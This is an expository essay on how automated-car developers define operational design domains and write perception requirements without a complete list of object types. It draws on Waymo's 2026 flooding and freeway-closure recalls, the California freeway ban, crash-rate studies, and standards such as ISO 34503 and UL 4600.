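Suppose an Australian fleet drives 10% of its miles on rural highways and has 95% of its kangaroo encounters there. Avoiding those highways cuts its mileage by 10% and its kangaroo encounters by 95%. If the fleet meets people on motorised skates equally often per mile everywhere, the same restriction removes only 10% of those encounters.

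A lower speed limit gives the car more time to respond to each object, though it doesn't reduce the types of object the car may meet. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 9 metres from 25 mph. A car that recognises an unfamiliar object late is therefore much less likely to hit it on a slow street.

### How the standards describe a domain

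SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, also gives the car industry's usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD). As Abrecht and colleagues quote it, the definition covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". A developer could therefore write "no cyclists" into a domain.

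J3016 does not list attributes in detail. The British Standards Institution published a detailed list in 2020 as PAS 1883, and ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts attributes into the same three main groups.

| Group | Examples | Can the operator enforce a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types, junctions, roadworks | Yes, with a map, except for temporary changes |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, daylight | Mostly, by suspending service |
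| Dynamic elements | Types and density of road users, emergency vehicles, the car's own speed | Only for the car's own speed |

Road users belong to the third group, where the operator has the least control. Developers still have to state which types of road user the system can handle, and that statement is another class list that may have the same gaps.

Developers have to decide how to treat object types that the description of a car's operating domain leaves out. If these types count as inside the domain, developers have promised to handle machines that nobody has invented yet. If they count as outside it, the car leaves its domain whenever one appears, and something has to detect that it has left.

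### Excluding an object that can still turn up

An operator can choose where, when, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, but not who or what enters a public road. SMIRK's developers could enforce their limit of one pedestrian in a simulation, whereas on a real street a second pedestrian can step off the kerb.

Suppose a developer excludes horses from the domain, and a police officer rides one into the street ahead of the car. If the car recognises the horse, it can pull over or request help from a remote assistant, but otherwise it drives on in conditions its designers did not plan for. Testers may not count the missed horse as an error because the specification did not cover horses, in which case the exclusion would improve the test results without making the horse or its rider safer.

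Excluding a type makes the car's task easier in one respect. The car has to recognise a horse well enough to stop, but it does not have to predict how the horse will move. A general detector for unknown objects could trigger the same stop, but such detectors produce false alarms.

Abrecht and colleagues argue that no description of a domain can include everything relevant. A description used to plan a route through an intersection, for example, might list the lanes, traffic lights, signs and road users. One used to test a camera system would also need the lighting, the weather, and the colour and texture of each object. As the detail approaches single pixels, the number of combinations becomes practically infinite. They conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse, approximate description, and recommend using it to plan data collection. They also recommend recording on real roads, so that the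 data include details nobody specified, and watching for unknowns after release.

This is a strong objection to any claim that a domain's contents are completely known, but a weaker one to restricting the domain to reduce risk, because an operator can exclude things without describing them. For example, a rule that limits cars to certain mapped streets and speeds below 25 mph keeps them away from moose, combine harvesters and motorway pile-ups without mentioning any of these.

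A domain's contents can also change while its description stays the same. When shared e-scooters arrived in Santa Monica, an operator's automated cars there would have met a new type of road user without any expansion of the service area.

### A mine, a city district and a freeway

How far a restriction limits variety depends on who controls entry. The table gives illustrative judgements for three kinds of domain.

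| | Fenced mine or port | Mapped city district | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of entry | Gates and permits | Almost none for people on foot | Legal limits, but few physical barriers at the ramps |
| Variety of objects | Low | Very high | Fairly low until a crash, a breakdown or roadworks |
| Speed | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | High |
| How a new type arrives | The site owner lets it in | Anyone brings it | It comes up a ramp or falls off a truck |

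A mine comes closest to having a complete list of the classes of object its driverless trucks may meet. Its owner can inspect every new machine at the gate, decide how the trucks should treat it, and refuse entry until the software is ready. The owner can also require each vehicle to transmit its position, so that driverless trucks do not have to rely on recognising it. Animals such as kangaroos can still get in by jumping the fence. Open texture also remains possible, but someone with authority can settle most doubtful cases before the object is on the road.

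Maps help with things that stay in place, such as a statue that looks like a pedestrian. But an operator can map every kerb in a city district and still learn about a new delivery robot only when a car meets one.

Freeways look simpler because the law generally keeps pedestrians and cyclists off them. But a driver whose car breaks down becomes a pedestrian on the shoulder, and road crews and police officers work there on foot. A developer might give these people little weight because they are rare, yet cars approach them at high speed. Waymo's experience in 2026 shows how hard these exceptions can be to handle.

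### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the recall filing published by NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The failure was that it continued after detecting the hazard, though it may not have determined how deep the water was.

Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This interim remedy covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo could apply it before a car reached the water, so it did not depend on the car judging the water correctly. The permanent remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

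The first restriction was probably too narrow. SFist (2026) reported that later in May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Weather controls depend on forecasts and on judgments about which roads flood, and either can be wrong for a particular street. Suspending all service avoids relying on them, but it also prevents trips that would have been safe.

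### Closed ramps and rows of cones

Waymo's cars failed in at least two ways around freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

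On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system had either failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car might detect the cones correctly and still cross them because it treated a slow truck as the greater danger. A better detector would not correct that weighting, just as it would not have corrected the order of the two rules that Waymo blamed for its school-bus recall.

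| Events in 2026 | What the cars did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 20 April | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Wrong response |
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs | Failed recognition |
| Bay Area, 18 May | Drove between cones into lanes with construction | Wrong priorities, failed recognition or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, 1 October to 9 November | Entered closed lanes | Not clear from Waymo's public statement |

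Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles in June and addressed both causes. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. It finished installing the update on 29 June. Waymo resumed public freeway rides in Phoenix a month later, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

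Using both a schedule of closures and the car's own recognition should work much better than using either alone. Suppose a fleet's routes pass 1,000 closures in a month, the road authority has announced 80% of them, and the cars recognise 95% from the signs and cones. With recognition alone, the cars miss 50 closures. If they also avoid every announced closure, they miss 5% of the other 200, or 10. This assumes that announced and unannounced closures are equally easy to recognise, but a crew that closes a lane in a hurry may put out fewer signs, so unannounced closures are probably the hardest to recognise.

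### Where a construction zone begins and ends

"Construction zone" is a category with unclear edges, and the official documents vary in how they describe it. Waymo's June filing refers to cars driving "at speed in freeway construction zones". NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026) refers to a car entering "a closed freeway construction zone". A car that passes roadworks too fast in an open lane fits the first description but not the second.

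The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used a narrower phrase in November, "active construction zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Under that wording, cones a crew puts out an hour before starting work may not mark an active zone, even though the lane is closed. An emergency repair may be active without being "pre-planned", the word in Waymo's filing for the Phoenix zones. A truck repainting lane markings at walking pace is also hard to classify, because the zone, if it is one, moves with the truck.

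These are mostly doubtful cases of the kind Hart described, and a drafter who anticipates them can settle them by rule. For example, a rule could say that a zone runs from the first warning sign to the last cone. Someone would still have to decide how to treat a cone that the wind has blown into the next lane.

Knowing whether it may use a lane and whether it must slow down is more useful to an automated car than knowing the name of the zone. An unattended row of cones and a busy work site can both close a lane, even if only one of them requires the car to slow down. "Closed lane" is a better category for this purpose than "construction zone" because it also covers a lane closed after a crash, but it has doubtful cases too. When highway patrol cars spread across a road to hold back traffic, no sign closes the lanes ahead of them, yet other cars may not pass.

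### California closes its freeways to Waymo

A Waymo car met that situation in November when it tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On 5 November, three other Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

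On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways under both its deployment and its driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and said that the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It then suspended freeway driving elsewhere. Until then, it had allowed freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

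Waymo then recalled all 4,488 vehicles in its driverless fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo's statement, quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), refers to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it, but does not give the cause. The incidents show that the June update had not solved the general problem of closures.

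These incidents are evidence about how to draw the boundary of a domain rather than about new object types, since cones, closure signs and police cars are all familiar objects. Banning driving in construction zones would rule out few of Waymo's trips, but a car can obey the ban only if it recognises the zone or has been warned. A ban on freeways rules out many more trips, but a car can obey it with a map. Waymo tried the first kind of boundary in the summer and had to fall back on the second in November.

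The wider exclusion may also move freeway trips onto city streets, where cars meet more kinds of road user and where closures and flooding also occur. Operators can't avoid every situation by removing locations from a map. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Officers can direct traffic at any intersection, so Waymo had to change the software, and it completed the update on 6 November.

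Officials can also narrow a domain while cars are using it. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, emergency officials can tell manufacturers to keep driverless cars out of an area during an incident, and any car already inside must leave. To comply, a car needs only its position and the area's boundary. This could protect firefighters from a car that fails to recognize what they are doing, but only after someone notices the incident and issues the order.

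### Fewer crashes and repeated mistakes

The recalls have to be weighed against Waymo's overall crash record. In September 2026 the company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and notes that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

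An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction in crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This is the best evidence that a car with an incomplete class list can be safer than a human driver within a restricted domain. Crash totals, like the distance test in ISO 21448, don't depend on a list of object types, because they include every crash regardless of cause.

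A domain with a low average crash rate can still include a dangerous part. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Freeways could differ even more. Suppose they made up 5% of Waymo's miles, people crashed equally often per mile on every kind of road, and Waymo's cars crashed as often as people did on freeways. If Waymo's crash rate on other roads were 86% lower than people's, its overall rate would still be 82% lower.

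The record also depends on the conditions Waymo chose. The company can suspend service when streets flood, but many people still have to drive home. A fair comparison therefore needs human crash rates from the same roads, hours and weather. A good record in one city also doesn't guarantee a good record in another. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared to handle.

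Recall filings can reveal a repeated fault before it has injured anyone, and they sometimes identify whether the car failed to recognise something or responded to it wrongly, but they seldom give a rate. Whether 11 closed-lane incidents is a high number depends on how many closures the cars passed correctly. The absence of collisions is only mildly reassuring. If the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a collision in each was below about 24%. That limit is far too high for a road crew standing behind the cones, so the DMV had good reason to act before the crash statistics showed any harm.

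## Writing a perception specification without a complete list

Limiting where a car drives reduces the variety of objects it meets, but its developers still have to specify what it must perceive there. This would be hard even if a class list could settle every possible case. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners who had difficulty writing requirements in advance. Their problems included specifying edge cases and telling annotators what to label.

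Under the sample pedestrian requirement, the system must report every pedestrian within 50 metres of the car's path, within a set time and with a set probability. Developers could rewrite it by defining classes differently, using human judgement as the standard, limiting the permitted error, or providing for amendments. They could also combine these changes. The test cases below are a woman who travels backwards in her wheelchair, a delivery robot and a kangaroo. A requirement to avoid any solid obstacle would cover all three, but it would not specify how each will move or how much caution the car should take around them.

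### Classes based on what the car must do

Instead of starting with what objects are, Mori and colleagues start with how a car has to behave towards them. They derived their legal categories from the German traffic code in four steps:

1. They extracted every duty the code gives the driver of an ordinary car. For example, the rule about letting people cross at a pedestrian crossing creates a duty towards pedestrians. It also means that the car has to perceive the crossing.
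2. They gave each type of object the duties that apply to any broader type it belongs to, so a bus has all the duties attached to vehicles. A database of English words, WordNet, supplied these relationships.
3. They merged types with identical duties.
4. They arranged the results in a tree, starting from objects that create no duties. If a category could go in several places, they used Germany's catalogue of traffic penalties to choose one.

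This produced 39 categories. Mori and colleagues then separated objects that differ in how badly a collision could hurt someone or how erratically they might move, bringing the total to 49. Finally, they added categories based on appearance, because a tree and a wall can require the same behaviour but look very different to an annotator or in camera images.

The researchers used expert judgement mainly in the safety step. They had to estimate from an object's size and rigidity whether hitting it would injure someone, and they chose to rank severity above erratic movement. The legal step is more mechanical, but any open texture in the wording of the traffic code carries over into it.

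With classes of this kind, the sample requirement becomes:

> The perception system must report every object within 50 metres of the car's path that the car may have to give way to, or that could injure someone in a collision, and must identify the duties that apply.

This version covers the woman in the wheelchair whether annotators call her a pedestrian or a rider, but it does not help the car predict that she will move backwards. The delivery robot's class depends on whether local law requires cars to give way to it. The kangaroo has no right of way, but hitting one can injure people in the car, so the requirement would apply to kangaroos even if nobody had thought of them.

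The categories leave out temporary states, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. A cautious default is also hard to find. Mori and colleagues found that most confusions between legal categories would make the car break a rule, and they identified only two acceptable conservative substitutes.

### Human judgement as the standard

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues argue that a full specification may be infeasible, partly because people do not agree on a definition of "pedestrian". They propose a more limited requirement: if a change to an image does not affect what people see in it, it should not affect what the software reports.

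Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into a test. They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise, and measured the visual change on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and labelled them "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image. The researchers then estimated how much an image could change before people's performance dropped. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, so the software's accuracy must also hold up to that point.

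None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. Added noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, only from 99.5% to 99.1%.

However, this test compares a model's performance on altered images with its own performance on the originals. In one illustration in the 2022 paper, a model passes after correctly classifying a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. A detector that never recognised a kangaroo could also pass. The approach also covers only changes that a formula can describe. The 2020 paper leaves changes of clothing to future work, so it does not deal with costumes.

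A stronger version would use people's answers directly:

> If at least nine in ten people who view a recording of an object within 50 metres of the car's path say it is a person, the system must report a person within the set time and with the set probability.

Developers then need a way to measure agreement. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, use the question of whether an object is a human being, which annotators can answer with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If n people answer, y say yes and c can't tell, then:

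> ambiguity = 1 − (1 − c/n) × |2y/(n − c) − 1|

If nobody can tell, the ambiguity is 1 by definition. Ten people could give these results:

| Answers | Ambiguity |
|---|---|
| 10 yes | 0 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 0.4 |
| 6 yes, 4 can't tell | 0.4 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 1 |

The score does not distinguish disagreement about the category from a poor view of the object. It also depends on the question asked. All ten people would say that the person on motorised skates is human, giving an ambiguity of 0, but they might split evenly between "pedestrian" and "rider".

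Some disagreement between annotators is simply error. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes two neighbouring figures that five people labelled. Four called one a pedestrian and the other a bicycle, while the fifth gave the opposite answer both times. The paper treats this as a clear mistake, unlike "soft" disagreements over images that are hard to judge. Small panels can also miss doubt. If 80% of people would say "yes" to an image, a panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time.

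Rules can settle some disagreements. Schwirten and colleagues describe a common rule that counts a cyclist waiting at a light as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground. But the foot may be hidden, and they conclude that no finite set of rules can cover every imaginable case. Longer guides also cause errors because annotators cannot remember all the rules.

Developers can leave out images that people disagree about. Schwirten and colleagues removed highly ambiguous examples from a detector's training data, using a model to estimate how annotators would have answered. The detector then reported fewer false pedestrians but missed slightly more real ones, especially people partly hidden from view. Removing ambiguous examples from the test data raised every score, but an easier test doesn't make the car safer. A better rule would accept either answer from the perception system and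 require the car to drive as cautiously as it would around the more vulnerable class.

The human standard works well for detecting the woman in the wheelchair, since almost anyone would recognise her as a person. It is less reliable for predicting her movement. Strangers misunderstood what Treviranus's friend Adam was doing when he travelled backwards, and people often disagree about what more ordinary pedestrians intend to do. In *PSI* (2021), a dataset in which 74 annotators judged pedestrians' intentions, more than 30% of cases included a moment when fewer than half the annotators gave the same answer.

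As written, the requirement doesn't cover the delivery robot or the kangaroo, because people would agree that neither is a person. The question "Could this move into the road?" would cover both without naming them, but someone has to think of it.

### Limits on perceptual error

Czarnecki and Salay treat perception as a kind of measurement. Engineers cannot measure a length exactly, so they estimate how far off the measurement could be and identify the sources of error. Czarnecki and Salay recommend doing the same for perception, with limits that depend on the driving situation. They name seven sources of uncertainty. The middle column gives examples for a wheelchair user.

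| Source | Illustration | How developers can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Is she a pedestrian or a rider? | Expert review, disagreement between annotators |
| Coverage of situations | Few training examples travel backwards | Counts of labelled features, field testing |
| Situation | A parked van hides the chair | Tests at different distances and levels of concealment |
| Sensors | The chair occupies too few pixels | Sensitivity tests |
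| Labelling | An annotator marks only the person pushing her | Comparison of several annotators' labels |
| Model | Nobody knows exactly what the network learned | Confidence measures |
| Operation | A camera is misaligned, or a new type of chair appears | Counts of unfamiliar inputs during driving |

Undecided cases belong in the first row, and unseen instances belong mostly under coverage and operation. The framework helps engineers identify what a single accuracy score may not show, but it has no formula for combining the seven sources into one figure.

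A requirement with illustrative limits could read:

> In daylight, the perception system must report every pedestrian who is within 50 metres of the car's path and at most half hidden. It must do so within 0.3 seconds and place them within 1 metre of their true position. It may fail for at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the same limit applies separately to wheelchair users.

The last sentence matters because averages can hide failures that affect small groups. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians, and a system misses half of them but only 2% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is still about 2.5%. By the rule of three, however, verifying the separate limit would take about 30,000 independent encounters with wheelchair users without a failure, far more than nuScenes contains.

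A system could meet this requirement while ignoring both the delivery robot and the kangaroo. Replacing "pedestrian" with "anything alive and more than half a metre tall" would cover the kangaroo but not the robot. The 1-metre limit would then also rule out the large distance errors that hopping can cause.

### What a proof about the planner guarantees

Limits on perceptual error let engineers prove things about the planning software, the part that decides when to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared. It may travel another 4.2 metres before a report arrives, and the report may overstate the distance by 1 metre. A planner that starts braking when the reported distance falls to 19 metres will therefore stop in time for a stationary pedestrian. The guarantee has this form:

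> If perception stays within its limits and the brakes perform as assumed, the car stops before reaching the pedestrian.

The proof does not cover what happens if perception exceeds its limits. Under the single-camera method described earlier, a kangaroo 19 metres away at the top of a half-metre hop could appear more than 10 metres farther away than it is. The proof also does not cover a delivery robot that the system was never required to report, so the car could hit the kangaroo or the robot without contradicting the proof.

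*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) allows for uncertain perception by adding a safety margin to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance. Its method limits the probability that the car needs more room than the planner has allowed. Developers using such a method must estimate how large perception errors are likely to be, and they have little basis for doing so for an object nobody has recorded.

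Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect perception errors to the overall risk of a crash. They divide the risk into patterns, each combining a driving situation with a sequence of errors that could cause a crash there. One example is a car waiting to turn left that fails to detect an oncoming vehicle. For each pattern, they multiply three probabilities:

> risk from a pattern = chance of the situation × chance of the errors in that situation × chance that the errors cause a crash

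Suppose the situation occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, the errors occur in 1 of 10,000 such situations, and half of those cases end in a crash. The risk from that pattern is 1 crash in 20 million trips. Engineers add up the risks from all the patterns and include a separate allowance for crashes that no pattern covers.

New object types fall largely within that allowance, which is the hardest part to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and basing the allowance on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data about human crashes apply to automated cars. That assumption is doubtful for novel objects, since people seldom crash because they failed to recognise a kangaroo as something to avoid.

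Their method also defines an error as any difference between the system's output and the correct output for the same sensor data. An undecided case has no single correct output, so engineers cannot count errors until someone chooses one. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists other choices that affect the count, including the labelling policy, the treatment of hidden objects and the area that matters for safety. A guarantee that relies on an error rate should state these choices too.

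### A specification that can change

Developers can also accept that the specification will need to change and write down how to change it. UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, provides a framework for this. It requires a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

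UL 4600 lists topics for developers to consider, but UL (2023) calls the lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. The things to consider over a product's lifetime include changes in object types. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The standard requires a company to justify its design but does not prescribe one, and it does not specify how much risk society should accept.

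UL 4600 also requires a company that excludes a hazard from the operational design domain to argue that the exclusion is safe. In the standard's example, a developer excludes snow but still has to show that a car caught in unexpected snow can stop in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough for the added risk to be acceptable. An operator that excluded kangaroos would have to make the same kind of argument about a kangaroo that jumped a fence.

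An amendable version of the sample requirement could read:

> The perception system must report every pedestrian within 50 metres of the car's path, in the set time and with the set probability. The current version of the labelling guide defines "pedestrian". The operator must record objects that the system cannot classify or whose movement differs greatly from the system's prediction, and review them within seven days. The operator must then amend the guide or the software, restrict driving, or record why no change is needed.

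The wheelchair user who sets off backwards would trigger a review even if the system had labelled her correctly, because she would end up metres from her predicted position. The delivery robot might trigger one because of its movement or because the system could not classify it. A change in the robot's legal status should also prompt a review, although the wording above does not require one. To cover the kangaroo, the operator should review the guide before starting service in Australia.

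The threshold for a review has to be high. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 passes 10,000 objects a day, the fleet passes 10 million. If only 0.01% of them trigger a review, the operator has 1,000 recordings to examine every day. Reviewers also need random samples to catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence, and these would add to that number.

Courts extend legal terms in a similar way. As Hart described, a judge compares a doubtful case with the plain ones. The judge also gives reasons, and later courts can follow the decision. Engineers should likewise record why they classed the motorised skater as a pedestrian, so that nobody reverses the decision by accident in a later guide or model.

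Unlike a judge, who hears arguments from both sides, a developer reviewing its own specification has an interest in the result. It could describe every missed person as an undecided case and amend the guide to excuse the failure. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor can come from inside the company and mainly audits the safety case for completeness and traceability. To prevent self-serving amendments, a regulator could require the operator to judge each incident under the version of the guide in force at the time and to publish any change that turns a failure into a pass.

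### Whether revision comes too late

A more serious objection is that companies revise specifications only after someone gets hurt. After the crash in Tempe, Uber changed how its software handled tracking histories and people crossing between junctions. A court can wait for a dispute before refining a definition, but refining one after a collision does not help the pedestrian who was hit.

Near misses can give an earlier warning than collisions. Suppose a new kind of object causes 100 near misses for every collision, and the operator corrects the software after ten near misses. If the events are independent, a collision has about a 10% chance of happening first. If 50 near misses occur before the corrected software reaches the cars, the chance rises to about 39%. A duty to revise therefore needs a deadline, and the operator may have to restrict driving in the meantime. Waymo's school-bus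 recall shows that a company can act without waiting for a collision, though later violations show that an amendment also needs checking.

Developers can use simulation even earlier, before a car has met the object. They can simulate a delivery robot that reverses at the kerb or a wheelchair user who travels backwards, and amend the specification if the car responds badly. For hazards that nobody has imagined or seen elsewhere, the operator depends on its cars to record something unusual, and the first unusual event could be a collision.
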